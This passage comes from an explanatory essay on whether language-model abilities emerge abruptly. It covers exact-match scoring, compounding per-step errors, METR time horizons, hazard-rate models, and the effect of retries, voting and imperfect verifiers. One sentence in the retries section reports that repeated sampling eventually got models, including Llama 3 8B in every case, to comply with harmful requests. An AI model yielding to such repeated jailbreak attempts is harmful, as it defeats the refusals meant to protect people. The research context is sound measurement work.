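Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, object that smoother scores do not explain the sudden rise in exact match, which is what evaluators care about. A model that goes from 3% to 77% has become a usable tool, even if p rose smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best score depends on what people want, and say they know of no research on whether human judgements of quality have thresholds of this kind.

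The two sides are partly talking about different things. The formula p^L accounts for a rise in exact match, as long as p rises. It implies that nothing sudden has to happen inside the model, but what the model is good for can still change suddenly. In the terms of the earlier table of jumps, the success rate changed sharply, and someone who had tracked p might have predicted this.

Tracking p is harder than it looks from the formula, because most tasks have several acceptable answers. Hu and colleagues point out that even a fixed string can be split into tokens in several ways. GPT-4's tokenizer, for example, can represent "123" as one, two or three tokens. For most real tasks, researchers therefore have to run the model and count its successes.

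### Jumps that partial credit may not remove

Wei and colleagues considered the scoring explanation in 2022, a year before Schaeffer and colleagues published their version of it. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that scoring long answers by exact match could make many small improvements look like one sudden jump, but thought this was at best part of the explanation.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" gives one reason to doubt that scoring explains every jump, which is that some jumps remain when answers earn partial credit. On three BIG-Bench tasks in which the model writes out its answer, the jump appeared under BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which all measure how closely an answer resembles a reference text. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that partial credit is not enough to make a score linear. BLEU counts matching sequences of words, so one wrong word can spoil several matches, and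 they found that BIG-Bench's version of ROUGE disproportionately favours models that make few errors. Token edit distance would be a cleaner check on the same three tasks.

Wei and colleagues also objected that models jump on multiple-choice tests, which don't require long answers. But in their own data, LaMDA's loss on three such tasks fell steadily even at sizes where its accuracy was no better than chance, which weakens the objection. This agrees with the smooth Brier scores that Schaeffer and colleagues later found.

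A model's loss can fall without the model getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wei and colleagues noticed that larger models gave less extreme probabilities. Suppose a small model answers two questions with two options each. It gives the right option a probability of 99% on one question and 1% on the other, so its average loss is 2.31. A larger model gives the right options 51% and 49%. Its loss is 0.69, and its Brier score has improved from 0.49 to 0.25, because it is no longer confident in a wrong answer. It still gets one of the two questions right, as the small model did.

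Smooth improvement in the loss on some multiple-choice tasks could hide a sudden gain in ability. When Wei and colleagues plotted the average log-probabilities of right and wrong options separately, the two moved together up to a certain model size and then diverged. Accuracy rose substantially over the sizes where they diverged, so the ability to pick out the right option may have developed over a fairly narrow range of sizes. The evidence is thin, because it covers only three tasks, one of which has just 32 questions. A better test would rescore many multiple-choice tasks by the gap between the probabilities of right and wrong options.

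### Sampling until a small model succeeds

Hu and colleagues kept exact match and measured very low success rates with a method called PassUntil. A model answers the same question repeatedly until an answer passes, and the number of successes is divided by the number of attempts. If the first correct answer comes on attempt 12,500, the estimated success rate is 0.008%. The researchers stopped after one or two successes and set an upper limit of about 100,000 attempts.

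The method needs tasks that a random answer almost never passes. On multiple-choice questions, lucky guesses would hide any small improvement. The method also tends to overestimate low success rates. If the true rate is 0.01%, sampling until the first success gives an average estimate of about 0.09%, because an early lucky success produces a very high estimate. The general trend is therefore more reliable than any single low estimate.

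Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with between 30 million and 2.4 billion parameters. On some tasks, the smallest models succeeded about once in 100,000 attempts, and the success rate rose steadily with size. One task was to name a film from a string of emojis. Wei and colleagues had listed this as a task that no model before PaLM could do, and the smallest version of PaLM that succeeded had 62 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues' 2.4-billion-parameter model named the right film about once in 380 attempts.

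For tasks like this, the ability seemed to appear from nowhere because the measurement was coarse. Progress was regular enough that results from the smaller models could be used to predict the largest model's success rate. The prediction for a set of programming problems was 5.99%, almost exactly the measured rate. For the emoji task, the prediction was 0.31% and the measured rate was 0.26%.

### When the underlying progress speeds up

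PassUntil can also show whether progress is steady underneath the score. If the success rate follows the formula of Schaeffer and colleagues, its negative logarithm, which is the total loss on the answer, shrinks by the same fraction every time the model doubles in size. A graph of ln(−ln(success rate)) against ln N is then a straight line. If the graph curves downwards instead, each doubling shrinks the loss by a larger fraction than the one before, which Hu and colleagues call accelerated emergence.

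Programming, the emoji task and a task about dates all gave nearly straight lines. The researchers then tried eight tasks in which a model has to pick up an unusual pattern from four examples. On five of these, the line bent downwards. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, so there were too few points to judge the line's shape.

These findings reverse two labels in the earlier catalogue, where Wei and colleagues had classed the emoji task as emergent and the unusual patterns as improving smoothly. The models and their range of sizes differed, but the contrast suggests that the shape of an ordinary accuracy curve is a poor guide to whether progress is speeding up.

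Hu and colleagues proved that having many steps does not make progress on a task accelerate, contrary to what several researchers had suggested. Their proof assumes that the success rate on each step follows the standard formula. The easy steps improve quickly at first, but the hardest step increasingly limits the result, so progress slows down.

Hu and colleagues propose instead that a network may contain several circuits, meaning groups of connections that carry out a particular computation, and that any one of them can solve the task. Suppose one circuit works better in small models but improves slowly with size, while another starts out worse but improves quickly. Once the second overtakes the first, the success rate rises at the second circuit's faster pace. A curve built from two circuits matched the results more closely than the standard formula did, but this was to be expected because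 it has more adjustable constants. Hu and colleagues describe their own test as superficial. They used 20 questions per task and did not look inside the networks for the circuits. Whether models learn some skills abruptly is a separate question that needs evidence from inside the models.

The same calculation can be applied to GPT-3's results on three-digit addition. The negative logarithm of the success rate is 6.5 for the smallest version, 4.7 for the version with 6.7 billion parameters and 0.22 for the largest. A 54-fold increase in size reduced this value by 28%, and the next 26-fold increase reduced it by 95%. If the value followed a steady power law, the larger increase in size would have produced the larger percentage reduction.

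The lowest scores are unreliable because 0.15% is only three correct answers out of 2,000, and a model that always answered 999 (the most common sum) would get about two. Lucky guesses could hide real progress among the small models. But the last step, from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters, is large even by itself, with the total loss on the answers falling to about one eleventh. Under the Chinchilla law, the same increase in parameters would reduce the part of the loss that depends on model size to about two fifths.

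Exact match therefore explains why the smaller versions of GPT-3 seemed unable to add, but it only partly explains the jump from 8% to 80%, because the probability of a correct answer was itself rising unusually fast.

### Why a steep curve does not establish emergence

Even a sudden improvement in the underlying probability would not by itself count as emergence for Krakauer and colleagues, who reserve the word for a new internal organisation. They give the example of a program that works only when it is complete. Its performance leaps when the programmer adds the last missing loop, but the programmer has only finished the program. Training a network on enormous amounts of text might likewise add the last piece of a procedure.

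They also doubt the popular comparison with phase transitions, such as water freezing. Temperature is a single quantity, and physicists can say exactly how the arrangement of molecules differs above and below the freezing point. The "scale" of a language model combines billions of interdependent parameters with a large, varied body of text. It is also unclear whether models on either side of a jump are in different states.

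In their view, before calling a sudden gain emergence, researchers would have to show that the ability is new and general, does not depend on memorised answers or other shortcuts, and is absent from simpler models. GPT-3's developers tested for memorisation by searching the training data for their addition problems. The PassUntil results count against the claim that smaller models lack the ability, at least for the tasks on which tiny models occasionally succeeded.

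Krakauer and colleagues find evidence from inside networks more promising, and this evidence need not involve any jump. Researchers trained a network only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. If the network really uses a compact model of the board to choose its moves, that would be emergence, even though the network had not been made larger and no score had jumped. Krakauer and colleagues are cautious even here, because a later study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics" and the evidence that the network relies on it is weak.

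### Why the probability of a right answer rises

The scoring account explains how a smooth rise in p could produce a flat line followed by a steep one, but not why p rises on a particular task or why it does so at one model size and not another. Wei and colleagues similarly noted that scoring only the final answer to a problem with several steps may hide progress on the steps, but that this cannot explain why the steps improve.

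Comparisons between model families show that performance depends on more than size. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion performed at about chance level, while PaLM did better with only 62 billion and less computing power for training. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have benefited from better training data, with more code and non-English text, and from a tokenizer that splits numbers into separate digits.

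Thresholds also fell once researchers knew an ability was possible. Training models to follow written instructions at first seemed to help only models with about 68 billion parameters or more, and it made models with 8 billion or fewer worse. Other researchers soon got a similar effect with 11 billion parameters and a different network design. No study has separated how much data, tokenizer and design each contributed to PaLM's advantage, because that would require training a large model again for each difference.

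## The case that small gains in reliability compound over long tasks

Writing a program that runs or a proof without gaps takes many steps, and one uncorrected mistake can spoil the result. If a model becomes slightly more reliable at every step, it can go from almost never completing such a task to almost always completing it. Rescoring the answers can turn this jump into a smooth curve, but it doesn't help someone who needs a working program or a complete proof. On this account, the jump is real for the user, although nothing changes abruptly inside the model.

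Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, made this argument in Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023). He compares a model to an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height increases continuously, but the share of jumps that clear the hurdle rises sharply, so whether progress looks abrupt depends on which is measured. Barak accepts that this explains many of the sudden gains reported in models, but not all of them. Real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, often require several steps in a row to go right. Barak likens them to a row of coins that must all come up heads. As the chance of heads on each coin improves, the chance of a full row rises steeply.

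### Success rates on tasks with many steps

Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p regardless of what happened earlier, and any mistake ruins the task. The success rate is then p^n, by the same product rule that applied to the tokens of an answer.

| Per-step reliability (p) | Mistakes per 1,000 steps | Success rate on 100 steps | Steps completed at a 50% success rate |
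|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 0.6% | 14 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 37% | 69 |
| 0.995 | 5 | 61% | 138 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 90% | 693 |

Someone who tested these models on single steps would find all of them good, but on the 100-step task the first almost always fails and the last usually succeeds.

The final column comes from turning the product rule around. To find the number of steps that a model completes at a success rate s, set p^n equal to s and take logarithms of both sides. This gives n × ln p = ln s, so

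n = ln s / ln p

When the error rate per step is small, ln p, where p is the accuracy per step, is almost exactly minus the error rate. The number of steps a model can complete in a row with a 50% chance of success is therefore about 0.693 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the number of steps. The same gain in accuracy adds far more steps when the model is already accurate. Going from 0.90 to 0.91 adds less than one step, while going from 0.98 to 0.99 adds about 35.

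*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress seem to be slowing when it is not. Suppose five successive models get single steps right 50%, 71%, 84%, 92% and 96% of the time. Each gain is smaller than the one before, but the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% success rate doubles each time, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16.

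### How wide the crossing is

The formula also shows how much a model has to improve for a task to go from unachievable to straightforward, if those mean success rates of 10% and 90%. For small error rates, p^n is close to e^(−n × error), which equals 10% when n × error is 2.30 and 90% when it is 0.105. The error rate therefore has to fall about 22-fold, whatever the value of n.

The success rate on a 100-step task rises from 10% to 90% as the error rate per step falls from about 2.3% to 0.105%. For a 10,000-step task, both error rates are a hundred times lower, so the task becomes achievable later. The ratio between them is the same, so the rise spans the same width on a logarithmic axis of error rate.

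On an ordinary axis, the longer task does look more abrupt. Models go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding at it within about 0.02 percentage points of per-step reliability, compared with about 2 points for the shorter task. Barak's coin graphs similarly get steeper with more coins because their horizontal axes show the probability of heads or its logarithm. If each generation of models removes a similar fraction of the remaining mistakes, the logarithm of the error rate is a better guide to how models improve.

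The loss on a single-step task also has to fall 22-fold to raise its success rate from 10% to 90%, because the success rate is e^(−loss). Compounding therefore explains why a long task stays out of reach until models are very reliable, but how sudden the change is depends on how fast the error rate falls.

Suppose that the error rate falls as a power of the computing power used in training, C:

error = constant × C^−a

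A 22-fold fall in error then requires computing power to increase by a factor of 22^(1/a).

| Exponent a | Increase in computing power that halves the error | Increase that takes a task from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 22-fold |
| 0.5 | 4-fold | 480-fold |
| 0.25 | 16-fold | 230,000-fold |
| 0.154 | 90-fold | 500-million-fold |

The last row uses an estimate from *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which calculates from the Chinchilla law that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much computing power. At that rate, a new ability would arrive too gradually to be called a jump. But better data and training methods also reduce errors, and individual skills can improve much faster than average loss does. For example, between the two largest versions of GPT-3, the loss on answers to three-digit addition problems fell 11-fold for 13 times the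 computing power, an exponent of about 0.93. At that rate, 27 times the computing power would raise accuracy on addition from 10% to 90%.

### Bounded and unbounded scores of the same progress

Unlike a success rate, which cannot exceed 100%, the number of steps a model can complete has no upper limit. Fogelson and colleagues show that these two measures can support opposite conclusions about the same models. They compare a leading developer, whose spending on computing grows exponentially, with one that has a fixed budget and benefits only from cheaper hardware and better methods. The table uses invented error rates for the two developers' models.

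| | Error per step, fixed budget and leader | Success rate on 100 steps | Steps at a 50% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 1% and 0.1% | 37% and 90% | 69 and 693 |
| Later | 0.1% and 0.001% | 90% and 99.9% | 693 and 69,300 |

Measured in steps, the leader's advantage grows from 10-fold to 100-fold. The cheaper model seems to be catching up when measured by success rate, where the gap shrinks from 54 percentage points to about 9. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap eventually closes on any bounded score that never falls as computing power increases. On most of the unbounded scores they examine, the gap persists or widens.

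Their example is two software engineers. One has to check an AI agent's code every few hours and wants as few mistakes as possible in each interval, so this engineer will gradually stop noticing any difference between the two models. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task and will keep benefiting from the better model. Both scores are valid, and the choice between them depends on what people value. A bounded score is better suited to some dangerous abilities, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, because most of the harm may become possible once a model passes a fixed threshold.

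The same distinction applies to successive models from one developer. Their success rate on a fixed task stays flat, rises, then flattens again, while the number of steps they can complete grows steadily. The success rate jumps when that number passes the length of the task.

### An experiment that isolates execution

Real tasks require knowledge and planning as well as accurate execution, so it is hard to tell whether failures come from accumulated slips. Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which only execution could go wrong. They gave a model a list of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. The list contained all the knowledge the model needed, and the sequence of words served as the plan.

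The researchers tested seven models whose parameters anyone can download: four from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and three from Google's Gemma 3 family, with 4 to 27 billion. In the main experiment, the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but the best of them, the largest Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. With a constant reliability of 0.99 per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Larger models kept going considerably longer than smaller ones, with no sign of diminishing returns, although the researchers thought four sizes were too few to fit a scaling law. Stored knowledge, which people often credit for the advantage of larger models, did not help on this task.

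The models were nearly perfect when the researchers tested looking up numbers and adding pairs of numbers separately. Their accuracy slowly declined when they had to keep a running total, even without looking up the numbers, and doing both together was harder still. A model can therefore be less reliable at a step within a task than at the same step in isolation.

Accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct record, accuracy was lower than at the start, so the length of the text was part of the problem. This drop was smaller in larger models and almost absent in those with more than 200 billion parameters. But the more errors the record contained, the more new errors the models made, and increasing model size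 did not help. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

Self-conditioning cannot explain the first mistake in a run, and under the strict measure of success, one mistake counts as failure. Self-conditioning matters more on tasks where a model could still recover, because it makes recovery less likely. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three more realistic tests of AI agents and estimated that between 20% and 48% of those failures resembled self-conditioning.

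Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier total was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers. Hiding older turns also helped models that did not reason. Telling models to check their previous total had mixed results, partly because they made mistakes while checking.

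The researchers then gave leading models of 2025 many words at once and looked for the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. No model that answered directly managed more than six words. Those that reasoned first did far better, as the table shows. The last column gives the per-step reliability that would produce each result if every step were independent.

| Model | Steps at an 80% success rate | Implied per-step reliability |
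|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |

A difference of less than 0.2 percentage points in per-step reliability corresponds to an 18-fold difference in task length. These models would be almost impossible to tell apart on a single-step test with a few hundred questions.

Adding up a list is an artificial task with one correct plan and no way to undo a mistake. Sinha and colleagues consider success on it necessary but not sufficient for completing long real tasks.

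### METR's time horizon

Real tasks are not divided into equal steps, and METR instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes three seconds. One of the longest, making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes about eight hours.

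METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no human times. Each AI model then attempted every task about eight times, and METR fitted a logistic curve to its results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task in human time, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, h was 59 minutes and β was about 1, so its predicted chance of success is 86% on a ten-minute task and 33% on a two-hour one.

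Time horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. Horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter but grew at about the same pace.

The time horizon describes how difficult a task is, and AI models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also requires a task to be a coherent unit of work. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems counts as doing a one-hour task a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work. Debugging a complex system can be a single long task, because each repair may reveal a problem that only someone who knows the earlier work can understand.

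The estimates are less certain for recent models, which can do most of the tasks. METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks, but had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more. In a separate analysis, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Strangely, when the analyst changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This happened because the fitted curve could drop more steeply without failures on easy tasks.

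In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord connected METR's curves to the compounding of errors. In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail, the chance of failing in the next moment is the hazard rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI agent has a constant hazard rate for each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then declines like the radioactivity of a decaying material:

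success rate = (1/2)^(t/h)

This is the product rule with minutes of human work in place of steps, and the time horizon h becomes a half-life. With a half-life of 59 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have about a 1.2% chance of failing in each minute of human work. How a task divides into steps doesn't matter, because an hour-long step is as risky as sixty one-minute steps.

Ord's model explains why an agent that can do one day's work may be unable to do two. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The model also implies that high reliability is possible only on much shorter tasks. The longest task an agent can complete 80% of the time is about a third as long as the longest it can complete half the time. For 90% reliability the fraction is about a seventh, and for 99% about a seventieth. If these lengths double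 every seven months, an agent that can do a task 99% of the time arrives about four years after one that can do it half the time.

For the success rate on a task of fixed length to rise from 10% to 90%, the half-life has to become 22 times longer, which takes about 31 months at that pace. METR's logistic curve, with β at 1, implies an 81-fold increase, which takes about 44 months. At this pace, compounding is too slow to take a typical task from unachievable to straightforward between one model and its immediate successor.

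The change can be faster for a particular task, because these curves average over tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR found that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on every task, it would succeed in all of six attempts on fewer than 2% of them. An average success rate of 50% can therefore include many tasks that are easy for the model and many that it cannot do, and a better model may move some tasks directly from the second group to the first.

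### Whether the risk of failure changes during a task

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate rise or fall as a task goes on:

success rate = e^(−(t/λ)^κ)

The constant λ sets the timescale. The hazard rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls over time if κ is below 1. Hamilton found κ values of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. This suggests that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it gets through the early part of a task, and that this effect is stronger in people, perhaps because they are better at correcting mistakes.

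The result persuaded Ord to withdraw the constant-hazard model in February 2026. He noted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that κ had changed little from one model to the next, and that progress came almost entirely from changes in λ. The Weibull and logistic curves fit the data about equally well, but they differ widely at very high success rates. The 99% horizon is about a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic curve. We therefore cannot tell from the data how close language models are to the reliability that much useful work demands.

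In a footnote to the original paper, Ord had mentioned another explanation for the falling hazard rate. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on half of the tasks and ten hours on the other half, with a constant hazard rate on each. Its overall success rate is 47% at one hour and 44% at two hours. The agent seems much less likely to fail after the first hour, but only because it has already failed at almost all of the difficult tasks.

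Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the usual success curves cannot distinguish these explanations. Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative because they show how much tasks differ. Zhao reanalysed METR's repeated runs and found no evidence that the hazard rate declines within a task. For most of the leading models for which the strictest comparison was possible, the results suggested that the hazard rate rises over at least part of the task.

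That conclusion assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this by asking Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned on, to do a chain of simple calculations in which each answer fed into the next. Some chains had 24 steps, and others had the same 24 steps followed by 24 more. In the first experiment, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long one. The implied error rate per step on those identical steps more than doubled, from about 0.6% to 1.4%.

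Zhao found the same effect in three more experiments, including one with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the difference on the first model and about half on the second. The models are small and the task is artificial, but the experiments show that per-step reliability can depend on task length. Doubling the length can then reduce the success rate by more than the product rule implies.

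When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value after step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, the error rate returned to its level on short tasks. An agent that can break up its work and check the intermediate results could avoid some of the added difficulty.

### Recovery, correlated errors and single hard steps

People and AI agents often notice their mistakes and fix them, whereas the product rule assumes that every mistake is fatal. If a model repairs a fraction r of its errors, its effective error rate per step is its original error rate × (1 − r). Better repair can therefore make a useless model useful even if it makes just as many mistakes. A model that makes a mistake on 5% of steps completes a 100-step task 0.6% of the time if it repairs none of them, 8% of the time if it repairs half, and 78% of the time if it repairs 95%.

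Kwa and colleagues found signs of such an improvement in METR's tests. They read 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 from late 2023 and 32 by OpenAI's later reasoning model o1. GPT-4 failed by repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 runs, while o1 did so in 2, although o1 gave up too early more often. The comparison is imperfect because o1 solved more tasks, so its failures came from harder ones.

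Recovery is still a weakness in many agent systems. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced the original error in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error typically entered less than a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, and none of the responses removed the error. The sample excludes runs that recovered and succeeded, so it cannot show how often agents recover. Another limitation is that an AI model did the annotation. But the results suggest that agents could fix many more of their errors by making better use of information they already have.

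Errors may also be correlated. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which repeated attempts at a task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. When errors cluster on certain tasks, a model's overall success rate is higher than its average reliability implies, just as it is when wrong digits cluster on certain sums. Tasks that differ in this way become achievable a few at a time, even if the model goes from usually failing to usually succeeding at each one over a narrow range of capability.

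Finally, one hard step can matter more than all the others combined. Suppose a model gets 99 steps of a task right 99.9% of the time but succeeds on the remaining step only 2% of the time. Its success rate on the whole task is 1.8%, and perfecting the 99 easy steps would raise it only to 2%. Raising the hard step from 2% to 50% would raise the success rate to 45%, although the average reliability per step would rise by less than half a percentage point. Almost none of this gain comes from small improvements compounding across steps, so explaining it requires finding out what improved the model at the hard step.

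Researchers often cannot tell beforehand which kind of task they have. Barak points out that people may not know how to break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts until someone has solved it. Even if they could forecast a model's loss exactly, they might not be able to say which tasks it would solve that a model trained with a tenth of the computing power could not.

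## How retries, voting and reinforcement learning amplify a low success rate

A model that gets a step right only 2% of the time will fail nearly every long task that depends on that step. But if a test can identify the right answer, the model can retry the step, and 200 tries will include at least one success 98% of the time. With retries, a small rise in the success rate on single attempts can greatly increase what the whole system achieves.

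Developers can also sample many answers and take the most common one (voting), or use reinforcement learning to make rare successes frequent. Retries and reinforcement learning need a way to check whether an attempt succeeded. Voting can work without one, but only if the model's errors are largely independent, so that wrong answers do not concentrate on the same choice.

### Retrying until an answer passes a check

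Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails once with probability 1 − p, and it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is therefore

success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers call this pass@k. The table works it out for 1,000 attempts.

| Success rate on one attempt | Average number of successes in 1,000 attempts | Chance of at least one success |
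|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| 1% | 10 | over 99.9% |

With 1,000 attempts and a reliable check, the first model usually fails and the third almost never does.

More retries make a problem solvable at a lower success rate per attempt, p, but p still has to rise about 22-fold to lift the chance of at least one success from 10% to 90%, whatever the number of attempts. With 1,000 attempts, p has to rise from about 0.01% to about 0.23%. The error rate per step on a long task has to fall by the same factor to lift the chance of completing it from 10% to 90%, because the chance of getting every step right follows the same formula as the chance of failing all k attempts, (1 − p)^k.

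*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) tested retries on models of that time. The table's last column shows what the formula would predict if every benchmark problem were equally hard.

| Model and benchmark | One attempt | Many attempts | Prediction for equally hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, issues in real software projects (SWE-bench Lite) | 15.9% | 56% after 250 | nearly 100% |
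| Gemma-2B, programming contests (CodeContests) | 0.02% | 7.1% after 10,000 | 86% |
| Pythia-160M, mathematics problems (MATH) | 0.27% | 57% after 10,000 | nearly 100% |

The DeepSeek result beat the best single-attempt system at the time, which solved 43% of the software issues. Retrying could also be cheaper than using a better model. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek solved 29.6% of the issues for about $11 in total, while single attempts with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

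Brown and colleagues also plotted the share of problems solved against the logarithm of the number of attempts. Models from the same family had curves with similar slopes, but shifted horizontally. A larger model therefore performed much like a smaller one given a constant factor more attempts, which fits nostalgebraist's view that larger models mostly do reliably what smaller ones do occasionally. One clear exception was that none of the eight Pythia models solved a single programming contest problem in 10,000 attempts, possibly because their training data contained less code.

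### Why benchmark averages rise more slowly

The benchmark results fall far short of the predictions because problems differ in difficulty. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. When p is 10%, that chance is 35% after ten attempts and 0.003% after 100. The average success rate over many problems improves much more slowly, and its negative logarithm often follows a power law in the number of attempts.

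*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how the failure rate on each problem can fall exponentially with repeated attempts while the average across a benchmark falls more slowly, as a power law. Suppose the problems in a benchmark have success rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The share still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is 9% after ten attempts, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000. The model soon solves the easy problems, and the ones that remain are those it hardly ever solves. The paper proves that the power law appears when the benchmark has enough problems with success rates near zero, distributed in a particular way.

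The pattern held on 128 mathematics problems and on repeated attempts to make leading models comply with harmful requests. Llama 3 8B complied with every request within the permitted number of attempts. It had no group of very hard requests, and its average compliance rate rose faster than a power law.

As with the averages behind METR's time horizons, a gradual rise in a benchmark score can therefore hide much faster changes on individual problems.

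### What an unreliable check does

The accuracy of the check limits how much retries can help. Suppose a model produces a right answer 0.01% of the time, and the check accepts 0.1% of its wrong answers. Only about 9% of the answers that pass will be right, and more attempts will not raise that share.

Proof checkers are nearly ideal verifiers because they check every step of a formal proof. Software tests are less reliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. For 35 of the 122 CodeContests problems they examined, the tests rejected solutions that the benchmark listed as correct.

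Many questions have no automatic check. For mathematics problems, one study selected answers either by taking the most common one or by using a reward model, a separate model trained to score answers. When the number of attempts with Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The selection method that gained most improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Taking the most common answer will miss a right answer that appears once in 1,000 attempts.

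### Voting and the threshold at one half

Voting works well when the right answer is already the most common one. Suppose a step has two possible answers, and each of a model's votes is independently right with probability p. The table shows how often the majority is right.

| Number of votes | Majority right at p = 45% | Majority right at p = 55% | Range of p over which the majority goes from 10% to 90% |
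|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 55% | 10% to 90% |
| 11 | 37% | 63% | 32% to 68% |
| 101 | 16% | 84% | 44% to 56% |
| 1,001 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 48% to 52% |

At a p of 55%, a model gives about 551 right answers in 1,001, with a standard deviation of about 16. A majority needs 501, so the vote is wrong only if the number of right answers falls more than three standard deviations below the mean. At 45%, the vote is right only if that number is more than three standard deviations above the mean.

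Adding votes sharpens this crossing, unlike adding retries. The range of p in the last column shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of votes. With enough votes, any rise in p from just below one half to just above it turns near-certain failure into near-certain success. If there are more than two possible answers, the right one only needs to be more common than each of the others.

Below the threshold, voting makes results worse. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports a test in which OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B judged coding work against a list of criteria. The model usually judged 80% of the criteria correctly and usually got the other 20% wrong. Voting brought accuracy on the first group close to 100%. On the second, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to zero with nine. The zero was guaranteed because the same nine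 runs determined the grouping. The overall score, which does not depend on the grouping, rose at first and then declined as votes were added.

### What shared errors do to a vote

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their votes are not independent. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that would produce an equally steady result:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

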